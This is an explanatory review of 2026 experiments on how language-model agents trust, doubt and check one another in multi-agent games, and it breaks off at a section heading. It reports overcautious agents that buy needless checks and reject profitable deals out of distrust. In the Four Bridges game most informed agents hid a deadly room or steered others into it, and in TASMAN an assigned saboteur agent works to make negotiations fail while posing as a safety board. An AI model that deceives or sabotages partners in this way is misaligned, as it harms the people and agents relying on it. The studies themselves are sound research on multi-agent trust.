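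Asking the agents to reason before they chose often made the decline worse. With 80 past rounds visible in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it gave only a decision, but only 7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. The written reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made retaliation easier to justify. Reasoning could also increase cooperation. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B almost never contributed without reasoning, but contributed in most rounds with it when it could see between 2 and 80 past rounds.

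### Forgiving agents among unforgiving ones

Liu and colleagues also paired agents that saw 2 past rounds, which they call forgivers, with agents that saw 80, which they call grudge-holders. These names describe how the agents tend to behave, since the researchers varied only the length of the history.

In the trust game, the mixed pairs cooperated less than pairs of forgivers, and within them the grudge-holder cooperated less than the forgiver, by 28 percentage points with Llama-4-Scout. In the three-player public goods game, the group earned less as grudge-holders replaced forgivers, and even one grudge-holder could draw the others into a cycle of punishment.

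A forgiver outnumbered by two grudge-holders still cooperated more than they did, by 33 percentage points with GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers regard this as resilience, but it also means that the forgiver contributed to the pool more often than the agents who shared the proceeds. An agent surrounded by unforgiving partners therefore suffers part of the harm caused by their distrust.

### When a breakdown is not caused by distrust

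*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which cooperation collapsed among agents that had reason to doubt one another, but doubt did not cause most of the collapse.

Groups of language-model agents played a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if enough of them take part. In the main version, five agents each chose to hunt the stag or a hare. Agents that chose the stag got 4 points each if at least three chose it, and 0 otherwise. Agents that chose a hare got 2 points each whatever the others did.

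An agent should therefore choose the stag if it thinks there is at least an even chance that two or more of the other four will. If each of them does so independently with probability q, that chance is

1 − (1 − q)⁴ − 4q(1 − q)³

The chance that at least two of the other four agents join the hunt reaches one half when q, the chance that each one joins, is about 0.39. Because the agent needs only two of them, it can sensibly join even if it thinks each is more likely to stay away. If the hunt needed all five agents, q would have to be at least 0.84.

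The agents chose in turn, and each saw what the earlier ones had reported. The simulator secretly reversed some agents' choices. If one of these agents chose the stag, the others saw a report that it had chosen the hare, with an invented justification, and the game also counted its choice as the hare. The agents did not know how many choices the simulator reversed, or whose. The experiment used seven models, and all the agents in a group ran on the same one.

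| Share of agents whose choices the simulator reversed | Success if the original choices had counted | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | 97% |
| 80% | 78% | 12% |

At the highest level of corruption, the agents' own choices would still have caught the stag in 78% of rounds, so most of the collapse came from the simulator reversing those choices. Even a group whose members trusted one another completely would fail every time, because all five would choose the stag and the simulator would reverse four of them, leaving only one agent hunting it. The group could succeed only if at least two of the four affected agents chose the hare and the simulator switched them to the stag.

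Honest agents chose the stag less often as corruption increased. An agent that had seen only stag reports was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag than one that had seen only hare reports. A simple rule that compares the share of stag reports with the required q matched 83% of the choices. But the five-agent game had no version without corruption, so the fall from 97% to 78% is only a rough measure of how much the false reports discouraged the agents. The experiment also changed the reports and the actions together, so it cannot show the effect of false reports alone.

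More distrust would have helped the honest agents when corruption was high. They averaged 1.70 points when three of the five choices were reversed and 1.44 when four were, but they could have averaged 2 by always choosing the hare.

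## Do language-model agents lose by doubting true warnings or by checking too much?

Language-model agents seem to lose both by doubting true warnings and by checking too much, but the evidence for excessive checking is stronger. In a 2026 benchmark, most models paid for tests that could not be worth their fee. Exact calculations confirm the waste, although it was often small. In a survival game, agents that questioned a true warning died about twice as often as those that did not, but the researchers did not control which agents doubted, so doubt may not have caused all of those deaths.

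### A warning about a death room

The game in *Four Bridges* has four agents and four rooms, three with food and one death room. An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents sharing one score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the death room, or fails to choose a room, loses a point. The agents talk for 35 seconds, then have another 35 seconds to cast a final vote for a room. One of them, the informed agent, learns in advance which room is the death room. The other three do not know that anyone has this information.

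The researchers ran this version 392 times with eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai, using four different models in each run. Most informed agents kept quiet or steered someone else into the death room. In 79 runs, the informed agent was honest and its warning reached the other three, so 237 agents were warned.

Three other language models measured scepticism by labelling each message without knowing the sender's role or which room was deadly. An agent counted as sceptical if it challenged the warning, asked for a justification or reasoned aloud about whether to believe it. The scoring excluded the agents' private notes, so an agent that silently disbelieved the warning counted as unsceptical.

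About half of the warned agents voiced scepticism, and 44% of these sceptics entered the death room, compared with 21% of the agents that voiced no doubt. If the informed agent took a food room and the other three spread out over the remaining rooms at random, each of the three would have a 33% chance of dying. The sceptics died more often than this, and the other warned agents died less often.

If the sceptics had merely suspended belief, they should have died about as often as agents who had heard nothing. They died more often, which suggests that some either took the warning as a sign that the room was worth having or had already chosen it. A reply from a related experiment fits both explanations. An agent that had already claimed the death room accused the informed agent of trying to trick the others out of a food room, and said it would stick to its plan.

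The scoring gives agents a reason for this suspicion. Suppose the other three agents have taken one room each, and the warning names the empty room. Let q be the probability that the empty room is the death room, with the remaining probability split equally among the other three rooms. An agent scores 2 − 3q on average if it enters the empty room alone and (1 + 2q)/3 if it shares another room. Sharing is better when q is above 5/11, or about 0.45. Before any warning q is 0.25, so an agent should avoid the empty room only if the warning is convincing enough to raise q above that threshold.

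The warnings were reliable enough to justify that much belief. The researchers classed only one of the 392 informed agents as lying outright without also doing something honest. Of the 327 agents who received any warning across all runs, only 20 received a false one from an uninformed player. But the agents didn't have these figures. They had also been told that nobody could identify the death room by looking, so they had good reason to question anyone who claimed to know which room it was.

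### Did doubt cause the deaths?

The link between doubt and death varies greatly between models. The table covers every warned agent that voted, including the few whose warnings were false.

| Model | Sceptical agents that entered the room they were warned about | Other agents that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2 of 3 | 3 of 35 |
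| Claude Opus 5 | 19 of 37 | 3 of 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 of 28 | 2 of 20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 of 16 | 6 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 27 | 4 of 18 |

Comparing agents only with others that ran on the same model still leaves an overall gap of about 27 percentage points, so differences in the models' general recklessness do not explain it. But the gap is close to zero for GLM and Sol and slightly reversed for Terra. Sol often questioned warnings but then usually obeyed them. Across all the models, about half of the agents that voiced doubt stayed out of the room.

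Agents may have doubted the warning because they already wanted the room, rather than choosing the room because they doubted the warning. The researchers checked whether the group's plan had already placed the agent in the death room when the warning arrived. It had in only 15 of the 237 cases, and 20% of those agents were sceptical, compared with 54% of the others. This makes it unlikely that agents were defending rooms the group had given them, but an agent could still have preferred the room without anyone proposing it.

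The quality of a warning could also have affected both whether agents doubted it and whether they died. Terra and Luna gave most of the honest warnings. Terra usually named the death room, while Luna more often steered others away from it without saying why. A vague warning may prompt more questions and be easier to ignore.

A second version of the game gives better evidence about cause. The researchers told all the agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, without saying which agent it was. At least one agent died in 88% of the honest runs of the original game, but in only one of 229 honest runs of the new version. More of the informed agents named the room outright in the new version, but that cannot account for the whole change, because someone still died in 81% of the original runs where the informed agent named the room.

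The extra sentence gave the agents a reason to think that a speaker could know what it claimed to know, but no instruction to be less suspicious. A speaker's capacity to know is the ability factor in Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula for trust. The result is good evidence that many agents in the original game died because they did not believe a true warning, whether or not they said they doubted it.

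The way an honest agent words its warning may also matter. In a further experiment, the researchers used two methods to make one model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest. The first adjusted the model's internal activity as it ran. At the strongest setting, the model gave long warnings, only 4% of the other agents voiced doubt, and nobody died in any of the 49 runs. The second method retrained the model, which then gave short warnings that 37% of the other agents doubted, and someone died in 22% of runs.

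To isolate the effect of doubt, researchers would have to set each agent's level of trust in advance and then give it true warnings. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes an experiment that set trust in advance but gave the agents only false testimony. The trusting agents believed it and wasted about 900 actions per run, while the distrusting agents lost nothing. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of distrust but not the harm from doubting true warnings.

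### An instruction to be sceptical

In another experiment, telling agents to be sceptical did them no measurable harm. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of three agents debate questions about common sense, morality and general knowledge. One or more agents received a false passage as extra information, but no agent had any reason to deceive the others. The agents ran on three openly available models, all far behind the strongest models of 2026.

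The researchers then added one sentence to every agent's instructions to warn that extra information might be wrong and tell agents to "verify it against your own knowledge and the task itself" before relying on it. When all three agents had received the false passage and the group decided by vote, this raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, with a clear gain in eight of the nine combinations of model and question type. When only one agent had the false passage, the added sentence helped in fewer combinations, by 6 to 10 points, because the other two agents could often outvote the misinformed one.

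The sentence recovered only part of the loss. Without it, groups in which all three agents had the false passage scored 14 to 47 points lower than groups with no passage.

When the passage was true, or there was no passage, the instruction changed accuracy under voting by −6 to +3 points. None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero, but each comparison covered only 98 to 148 questions, so a modest drop in accuracy could have gone undetected.

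The debates and the game probably differ mainly in how much a sceptical agent knows without the passage or warning. Debating groups with no extra passage answered between 83% and 90% of the common-sense and moral questions correctly, so a true passage could add little. For Llama-3.3 working alone, a true passage raised accuracy by 3 points on the common-sense questions and 5 on the moral ones. An agent that ignored a true passage would therefore lose very little, whereas an agent that ignores a true warning in *Four Bridges* has to guess, because it knows nothing else about the rooms.

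The general-knowledge questions are a harder test of this explanation. Groups answered only about half of them correctly without help, and a true passage raised Llama's accuracy by 18 points. Agents that rejected true passages would have done much worse on these questions, yet the instruction did no measurable harm. This may be because it told agents to check the passage, not to reject it. In Sperber and colleagues' terms, this is vigilance, which is compatible with trust. The agents in the game could only question the speaker, because they had no other way to check a warning.

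The agents in the game also competed for the food rooms, so they could suspect that a warning was a trick to keep a good room empty. Nobody in the debates gained from another agent's mistake, so the agents there had less reason to believe the opposite of what a passage said.

Becker and colleagues also had a separate agent do the checking. Before the vote, this agent listed the claims in the debate that the question itself did not support. Its report never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on the moral questions by 7 to 8 points for two of the three models. The researchers think the report did not help because the debating agents had already stated their answers when they saw it.

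### When a check is worth buying

A check has value only if it could change what an agent does. Its value, which economists call the value of information, is the average result of the agent's best decision with the check minus the average result of its best decision without it. The check is worth buying if this value is larger than the fee.

Suppose a buyer gains 1,000 from a safe car and loses 3,000 from an unsafe one, so she should buy only if the car is at least 75% likely to be safe. She can pay a mechanic who is never wrong, then buy the car if he reports that it is safe and walk away if he reports that it is not.

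| Chance that the car is safe | Best decision without the report | Average result without it | Average result with it, before the fee | Most she should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Buy | 960 | 990 | 30 |
| 90% | Buy | 600 | 900 | 300 |
| 75% | Either | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| 50% | Walk away | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 10% | Walk away | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The report is worth most when her estimate is exactly at her threshold, because she is least sure what to do then. It is worth much less if she already has a good reason to buy or walk away.

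A less reliable check can be worth nothing. Suppose the mechanic is right only 80% of the time, whether the car is safe or not, and the buyer is already 95% sure that it is safe. If he calls it unsafe, her estimate should fall to about 83%, which is still above 75%, so she should buy the car whatever he says. She should not pay even a small fee for his report, although it would improve her knowledge of the car.

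### A benchmark of trust and checking

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether models make such decisions well. They built 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test a partner or pay for protection. The instructions state all the relevant probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best decision at every point.

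One scenario has three jobs, and the first and last need the same skill. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at it. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. For each job, the model can delegate for free or buy a backup. A backup guarantees the result, but the model learns nothing about the partner. After the first job, a software change may alter the partner's ability. Failure on the last job costs 12, and a backup for it costs 3.5.

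If the partner succeeds at the first job, it has a 0.735 chance of succeeding at the last. Delegating the last job then costs 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 on average, which is less than the backup costs. If the partner fails at the first job, the chance drops to 0.51 and delegating would cost 5.88 on average, so the model should buy the backup. A model that buys a backup for the first job gets no such evidence about the partner and should buy one for the last job too. Delegating the first job therefore provides free information that saves about 0.23 on average.

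GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios, or 96.9%. The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of scenarios.

In 74 of the scenarios, the model was told that one of two partners might later be replaced, and it could pay to test one of them before work began. Testing was a mistake in 32 of these scenarios and the best choice in the other 42.

| Model | All three decisions optimal, across all 324 scenarios | Needless tests bought, out of 32 | Needless tests with no value even before the fee | Useful tests skipped, out of 42 |
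|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 15 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 18 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 8 | 5 |

Together, the seven models bought a needless test in 108 of 224 opportunities (48%) and skipped a useful one in 21 of 294 (7%), so their errors were mostly from checking too much. Of the needless tests, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved the later decisions. Haiku often made both mistakes, buying 21 needless tests and skipping 8 useful ones, so teaching it simply to check less would make some of its decisions worse.

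In all but one of the needless tests, the models tested the partner who was certain to stay. Testing that partner makes more sense, since information about the other may soon be out of date. The models' choices seem to reflect that the information would last, but not that it would be worth less than it cost.

In one scenario, an archive team can pay 0.30 to try out a junior source. The trial lowers the team's expected later costs by only 0.046, so buying it raises the expected cost of the whole task by about 0.25, from 10.009 to 10.262. Every model except Sol bought the trial. Gemini's trial succeeded, and Gemini then made the best decision at both remaining stages, so its later work showed no sign of the waste.

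The loss in this example is only about 2.5% of the cost of the task. The average error across the whole benchmark was also small, ranging from 0.2% (Sol) to 8% (Haiku) of the difference between the best and worst available choices. Needless checks would matter more if agents made thousands of such decisions or if each check delayed the work.

### Do models check because they distrust?

A model that runs a needless test may distrust its partner, or it may simply favour gathering information. A scenario about contracts gives clearer evidence of excessive caution. The best choice is to keep the default contract if a partner's work passes a quality check, and to switch to a contract that encourages more effort if it fails. Gemini and Sonnet chose the effort contract after a pass and a more protective guaranteed contract after a fail. Both models were right to choose more protection after a fail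 than after a pass, but they chose more than they needed in both cases.

In other scenarios, models pass up information that they could get through ordinary work. In one, a model can follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both has a slightly lower expected immediate cost (1.837, compared with 1.860 for following one), but the model then learns only whether at least one route worked, not which adviser to rely on next time. Over all three rounds, reserving both costs about 0.60 more on average (9.282, compared with 8.681).

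In 15 scenarios, the cheapest first step was a mistake for this reason. Haiku took that step in all 15 and Sonnet in 14, while Sol never did. Seven of these scenarios have a matching version in which the model has to pay for an explicit audit to get early feedback. Sonnet correctly bought the audit in all seven matching versions, but it chose wrongly in all seven originals, where the information came from ordinary cooperation.

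Sonnet therefore spent money on tests it did not need and missed information it could have got by relying on a partner. Similarly, the purchaser who stops ordering from a reliable supplier never finds out that she is reliable. However, Sonnet's mistake did not necessarily come from a low opinion of its partners. It may have failed to take into account that delegating work is also a way to learn about them.

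Poor estimates of reliability do not seem to be the main cause either. In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probability that each partner was in a good or bad state. GPT-6 Luna then corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of its eight but made five new ones. Since each model went through each scenario only once, some of these changes may be due to chance.

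The benchmark also makes calibrated trust easier than usual, because it gives the model the failure rate for each kind of partner and the penalty for each mistake. The needless tests are therefore hard to excuse as caution about unknown risks, but the benchmark cannot show how much a model should check when it lacks these figures.

### Measuring trust by what agents pay to check

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) studied how agents' checking changes as they get to know a teammate. In an escape-room game, each of four agents knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles. The team escapes if an agent submits a password made up of all four correct answers. An agent cannot see its teammates' answers, but it can see who has endorsed them and can use them in the password.

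Each agent starts with four coins. In every round, it can pass, pay one coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it for itself, or submit a password. A correct password lets every surviving agent escape with its remaining coins, but a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, a randomly chosen agent dies.

By a rough calculation, a check is worth buying in this game only if the teammate is quite unreliable. Suppose an agent doubts only one of the four answers and nobody else is going to submit. If that answer is right with probability p, submitting immediately earns 4p coins on average. Checking first leaves the agent with three coins and a 25% chance of dying before the next round, for an average of 2.25 coins. Checking is therefore better only if p is below about 0.56. If the password is certain to be right, checking costs the agent 1.75 coins on average,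 1 for the fee and 0.75 for the risk of waiting.

The same model controlled three of the agents, while the fourth, D, followed a script that determined when its answers were right. For comparison, Chen also ran each model without memory of earlier games. If a model checks less with memory than without it, Chen counts the difference as trust. This separates trust from a model's general caution, which varies a great deal.

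The table shows the average number of checks per game in the games where D's answer was correct.

| Model | Without memory | D is always right | D is wrong only in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

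When D was reliable, the four more capable models checked roughly 60% to 85% less than they did without memory. GPT-5.4-mini reduced its checking by a smaller amount, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. These are all older models, so the pattern may not hold for their replacements.

The reduction in checking partly reflects trust in teammates other than D, because an agent with memory also knows that they have been reliable and that the team has escaped before. GPT-5.1 made about 2.4 fewer checks per game, but only about 0.1 of that reduction came from checking D's puzzle less, because it had rarely checked D in the first place. Chen therefore measures something closer to trust in the whole team.

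### How trust breaks and recovers

To test how trust breaks, Chen had D answer correctly for three games and then fail twice. In the games where D was right, Opus averaged 2.5 checks, compared with 1.3 when D never failed, and Sonnet averaged 2.9, compared with 2.2. Nobody told the other agents about D's mistakes, so they had to infer them from conflicting answers or from the death of an agent that had submitted a wrong password.

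A single failure in the first game made almost no difference to how much Sonnet checked, but Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking about as much as its memoryless version, despite ten correct answers in a row from D.

The models also differed in whom they suspected. After D's early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28% at D, up from 3%. The share for Opus and Sonnet stayed at about a quarter, as it would if they checked all four puzzles equally. So when Opus became more suspicious, it also spent coins checking teammates that had given it no reason for doubt.

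Trust recovered more slowly than it formed. When D answered correctly again after a failure, most models gradually checked it less, but by the end of the 11 games they usually still checked it more than they did a D that had never failed.

The timing of the failures also affected whom the models checked. When D failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D. When D failed in the first and fifth games, the share was only 24%, although the second failure was more recent. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that agents remember a simplified story about their partner, and that two failures in a row fit the story of an unreliable partner better than two separate ones. The total number of checks was almost the same in both cases, at 2.1 per game for Sonnet and between 2.2 and 2.3 for Opus.

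### The cost of never settling

Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst in every version of the game. When D was always right, its agents finished with an average of 0.86 coins each, compared with 3.80 for GPT-5.1. Checking fees explain only part of this, because the three agents made 5.7 checks per game between them, so each spent on average fewer than two of its four coins.

The rest of the loss came from failing to act. In the versions where D sometimes failed, 99% of deaths among Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents occurred because nobody submitted a password, and 1% because an agent submitted a wrong one. Fewer than half of its agents survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's. This does not prove that distrust caused the indecision, because Gemini 2.5 Flash may have been a weaker player that both checked too much and struggled to decide.

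Among the other models, the best policy depended on whether their teammate D was reliable. Chen found that Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 3.79 coins per agent and Sonnet 3.08 when D was reliable. When D failed in the first two games, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned about half as much, 1.92, while Sonnet still earned 2.71.

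## Does knowing whom to trust help negotiators reach agreement?

Knowing whom to trust helps negotiators reach agreement only if they then settle with the reliable partners, and language-model agents often don't. In a 2026 experiment, agents usually worked out which partner was a saboteur, but around half or more of their negotiations still failed unless they had guidance on using what they knew. Distrust caused some of these failures, and hard bargaining caused many others.

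### Five parties and a saboteur

TASMAN, an experiment by Sarker and colleagues, builds on a negotiation game that Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*. In each game, five parties negotiate a public project, such as permits for small freight depots in Chicago. They must settle five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. The parties take turns proposing a complete deal, which passes if at least three of the other four accept it. If no deal passes within 15 rounds, the negotiation fails.

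Each party has private scores for the options, and a deal is worth at most 100 to it. Its reservation value is the score it gets if there is no deal. In one game, a delivery company called SkyDrop has a reservation value of 62. It gives 44 points to its favourite noise rules, 27 to its second choice, and 3 and 0 to the other two. Its first choices on the remaining four issues add up to 56. A deal without either of its top two noise rules is worth at most 59 to SkyDrop (56 + 3), which is less than it gets with no deal. But it can give up its favourite, since a deal with the second choice could still be worth 83.

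One party is a saboteur with a reservation value above 100, so it does best when every negotiation fails. It poses as an aviation safety board and is told to keep its public statements consistent with that role. The other four are honest. In the main version, two are hard bargainers, told to reject any deal only slightly above their reservation value unless they have strong evidence that the others will offer no more. The other two are pragmatic dealmakers, who accept a deal above their reservation value if it includes one or two of their priorities. A second version has one hard bargainer and three dealmakers.

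Sarker and colleagues set the scores so that every game had 7 to 10 deals acceptable to all four honest parties. Those four could pass any of these deals without the saboteur's vote.

The same five parties play 20 different games in a row. The agents cannot see transcripts of earlier games while they negotiate. They carry over only a private trust score for each partner, which starts at 0.5. Each condition has ten such series, or 200 games.

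### Three ways to score trust

The first method adapts the beta reputation system, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed for online markets in *The Beta Reputation System*. It uses the formula that TRAVOS starts from, with a forgetting factor that gives old evidence less weight. The original system pools ratings from many customers, but each TASMAN agent relies only on its own observations, so false reports from rivals cannot distort its scores.

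In TASMAN, the language model only counts good and bad events, and ordinary code does the arithmetic. For example, the model counts a good event when a party accepts an offer that meets its stated conditions, and a bad event when a party demands an option and then rejects it without explanation when someone offers it.

Suppose that after the first game, SkyDrop counts three good events and one bad one for the city's transport department. The code scales the evidence from each game to a total of 1, here 0.75 good and 0.25 bad:

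trust = (0.75 + 1) / (0.75 + 0.25 + 2) ≈ 0.58

In the second game, SkyDrop counts two good events and no bad ones. The code multiplies the old evidence by 0.9 and adds the new:

good = 0.9 × 0.75 + 1 = 1.675
bad = 0.9 × 0.25 + 0 = 0.225
trust = (1.675 + 1) / (1.675 + 0.225 + 2) ≈ 0.69

The second method is a fixed rubric of five measures of obstruction, on which the agent rates each partner. These include how often the partner voted against a deal that failed by one vote, and how often it rejected deals that most others accepted. The third is free judgement, where the agent chooses its own criteria. In both of these methods, the new trust score is 70% of the old score plus 30% of the mark for the latest game, so even the worst mark lowers a score of 0.5 only to 0.35.

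### Finding the saboteur was not enough

Sarker and colleagues focus on two small models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind the strongest models of 2026. They count the saboteur as identified when it is the partner an honest agent trusts least. An agent guessing at random would identify the saboteur a quarter of the time.

By the fifth game of the main version, agents identified the saboteur in at least 82.5% of assessments with every method. Over all 20 games, Gemini was most accurate with free judgement, which was right about 98% of the time, compared with 74% to 77% for the rubric. Grok was most accurate with the rubric, which was right more than 95% of the time, compared with 75% to 89% for free judgement. The beta system was right between about 90% and 95% of the time for both models.

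Even so, when agents had only the scores, between 47% and 64.5% of games ended without a deal. No scoring method significantly raised the agreement rate above that of agents without trust scores.

The researchers then added guidance on how to use the scores. They told voters that a tolerable deal backed by trusted partners is probably close to the best they can get, but that they should doubt the motive behind the same deal from a distrusted partner. They told proposers to give up on a vote they could not win and satisfy everyone else. The table shows the share of games that ended in a deal, where "main" means games with two hard bargainers and "second" means games with one.

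| What the agents had | Grok, main | Grok, second | Gemini, main | Gemini, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5% | 45.5% | 47.0% | 36.5% |
| Beta system, no guidance | 45.5% | 35.5% | 53.0% | 45.0% |
| Beta system with guidance | 50.5% | 68.5% | 50.5% | 46.0% |
| Free judgement, no guidance | 46.5% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 48.5% |
| Free judgement with guidance | 53.5% | 68.5% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
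| Every score fixed at 0.5, with guidance | 36.5% | 49.0% | 41.5% | 31.0% |
| Random scores with guidance | 46.5% | 55.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |

With guidance, Grok reached agreement 9 to 23 percentage points more often than without trust scores, depending on the method and the version. Gemini's agreement rate did not change significantly in the main version. Its largest gain was 16 points, in the second version, and most of that gain appeared before guidance was added.

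The last two rows are controls, which test whether the guidance would have worked without any real information about the partners. With every score fixed at 0.5, agreement fell by 5 to 5.5 points in three of the four cases. Real scores did better than fixed ones in all twelve comparisons and better than random ones in eleven. The information in the scores mattered, but the size of its effect is uncertain because the rates in the table have margins of error of about 5 to 12 points either way. Agreement also rose by 10 points for Grok in the second version when the scores were random. This may be chance, but it is also possible that the guidance alone contributed to the gains.

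### The trust-agreement gap

Sarker and colleagues use the term "trust-agreement gap" for the value that agents leave unused. The gap is the difference between the agreement rate a model actually reaches and the highest rate it could reach with the same trust scores if given the best instruction for using them. Nobody can try every instruction, but any instruction that raises the agreement rate shows that the gap is at least as large as the increase.

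To find a minimum for this gap, the researchers took the scores that Grok had formed without guidance and gave them to Grok agents that had guidance. In the second version, with scores from the beta system, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66%. The gap was therefore at least 30.5 percentage points, and better use of the same scores would have prevented about 47% of the failures. The minimum was 28 points with the rubric and 16.5 with free judgement. In the main version it was only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance.

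Letting the guided agents form their own scores made no further measurable difference. So Grok improved in the second version because it used its trust scores differently, not because the scores were more accurate.

The scores themselves may have done harm, which would explain part of the gap. Without guidance, Grok reached agreement in 35.5% of the second version's games when it had scores from the beta system, and in 45.5% when it had no scores. The margins of error overlap, so this drop may not be real. If it is, telling agents whom to distrust without telling them how to respond made them worse negotiators.

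Guidance changed Gemini's agreement rate by only −3.5 to +4 points compared with scores alone, so this test showed no gap for Gemini. A gap might still appear with a different instruction.

### Refusing a good offer because of who made it

The clearest sign of harmful distrust is in how agents voted on offers above their own reservation value. Honest agents accepted 46% to 58% of these offers when their trust in the proposer was above 0.55, but only 18.5% to 42% when their trust was below 0.45.

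A deal in TASMAN is worth the same to a voter whoever proposes it, because it takes effect exactly as written and ends the game. The proposer's character matters only as a clue to whether a better deal is still possible. Some agents still treated their distrust of the proposer as a flaw in the deal itself. One Gemini agent wrote that low trust in the proposer "makes this deal objectively bad for me". After noting that its trust in the proposer was 0.29, a Grok agent rejected a deal worth 77, although it would get 67 without a deal.

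With most methods, the saboteur had made 69% to 100% of these distrusted offers. The saboteur may have made some of them to look cooperative, but an honest party would still have gained if one had passed. Sarker and colleagues do not report how many would have passed if the distrustful voters had accepted them.

Distrusting the saboteur could also help agents reach agreement. Guidance widened the gap between how often Grok agents accepted offers from trusted and distrusted proposers, yet they reached more deals. They accepted more offers from partners they trusted and more often designed deals to pass without the saboteur's vote. Across the conditions examined, 41% to 52% of proposals with guidance were designed this way, compared with 0% to 13% when agents had no trust scores.

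### Mistaking a hard bargainer for a saboteur

When Gemini used the rubric, only 27% to 30% of its votes on offers from distrusted proposers were on the saboteur's offers. Most were on offers from honest hard bargainers. The rubric makes this mistake likely because it measures a vote's effect but not its motive. If a deal fails because the saboteur and a hard bargainer both reject it, the rubric assigns them equal blame, even though the saboteur wanted the talks to fail and the hard bargainer wanted better terms.

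The rubric also left little room for error. The saboteur scored between 0.39 and 0.48 on average, and for Gemini the other partners averaged only about 0.15 higher. An honest partner could therefore rank above the saboteur and still fall below 0.45.

The beta system avoids much of this problem because its rules do not count firmness or rejections as bad events. Honest partners scored 0.75 to 0.80 on average, while the saboteur stayed near its starting score, at 0.42 to 0.51. The system distinguished them mainly by raising the honest parties' scores for cooperating.

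Agents who judged freely could make the opposite mistake and trust the saboteur. Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56 when they had guidance, while its dealmakers gave it 0.31. Hard bargainers often took the saboteur's steady refusals as a sign of reliability, while dealmakers took them as unwillingness to cooperate. The same named parties always played the same roles, so something other than bargaining style may explain part of the difference.

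People also read hard bargaining as bad faith. *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier, 2023) reports an experiment on this, in which 173 people negotiated by chat to buy a factory. The buyers could build their own for 30 million euros, and the seller, an experimenter following a script, had another offer of 12 million, so any price in between would benefit both sides. The negotiations failed 14% of the time when the seller matched every concession in full, and 68% of the time when the seller conceded only a quarter as much as the buyer.

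Buyers who faced the tougher seller were angrier and more inclined to believe that their counterpart "wanted the negotiation to fail". In the researchers' analysis, both reactions helped explain the failures. But many buyers walked away from a profitable deal. Raising an offer from 11 to 20 million would have brought the tougher seller down from 31 to 28.75 million, still 1.25 million less than the cost of building. The buyers' pay did not depend on the outcome, so they could refuse out of anger without losing money.

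### Rejecting a deal because it will fail anyway

In most of the failed TASMAN games, an honest party proposed a deal acceptable to all four honest parties, but the saboteur and one hard bargainer rejected it. In the main version, this happened in about 90% of the failed games where Gemini had trust scores, and in up to 48% of those where Grok had them.

The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, and sometimes used this knowledge to justify rejecting a deal itself. In the last round of one game, a Gemini agent reasoned that the saboteur would probably refuse, "leading to the deal's failure regardless of my vote". It voted no, and the game ended without a deal.

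This reasoning gets the voting rule backwards. A deal can pass despite the saboteur's rejection, but only if every honest party accepts it. Suppose each of the other two honest voters has an 80% chance of accepting. If the saboteur is certain to reject, the agent's vote decides the result whenever both others accept, which happens 64% of the time. If the saboteur were certain to accept, the agent's vote would matter only when exactly one of the others rejected, or 32% of the time. An agent that has correctly identified the saboteur should therefore take more care over its vote. When agents cast the deciding rejection, they recognised that their vote was decisive in only 0.8% of cases.

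A Grok agent made a related mistake about an honest partner. It rejected a deal because it expected both the saboteur and the city's transport department to reject it too. The transport department accepted, and the deal failed.

### Refusals that had nothing to do with distrust

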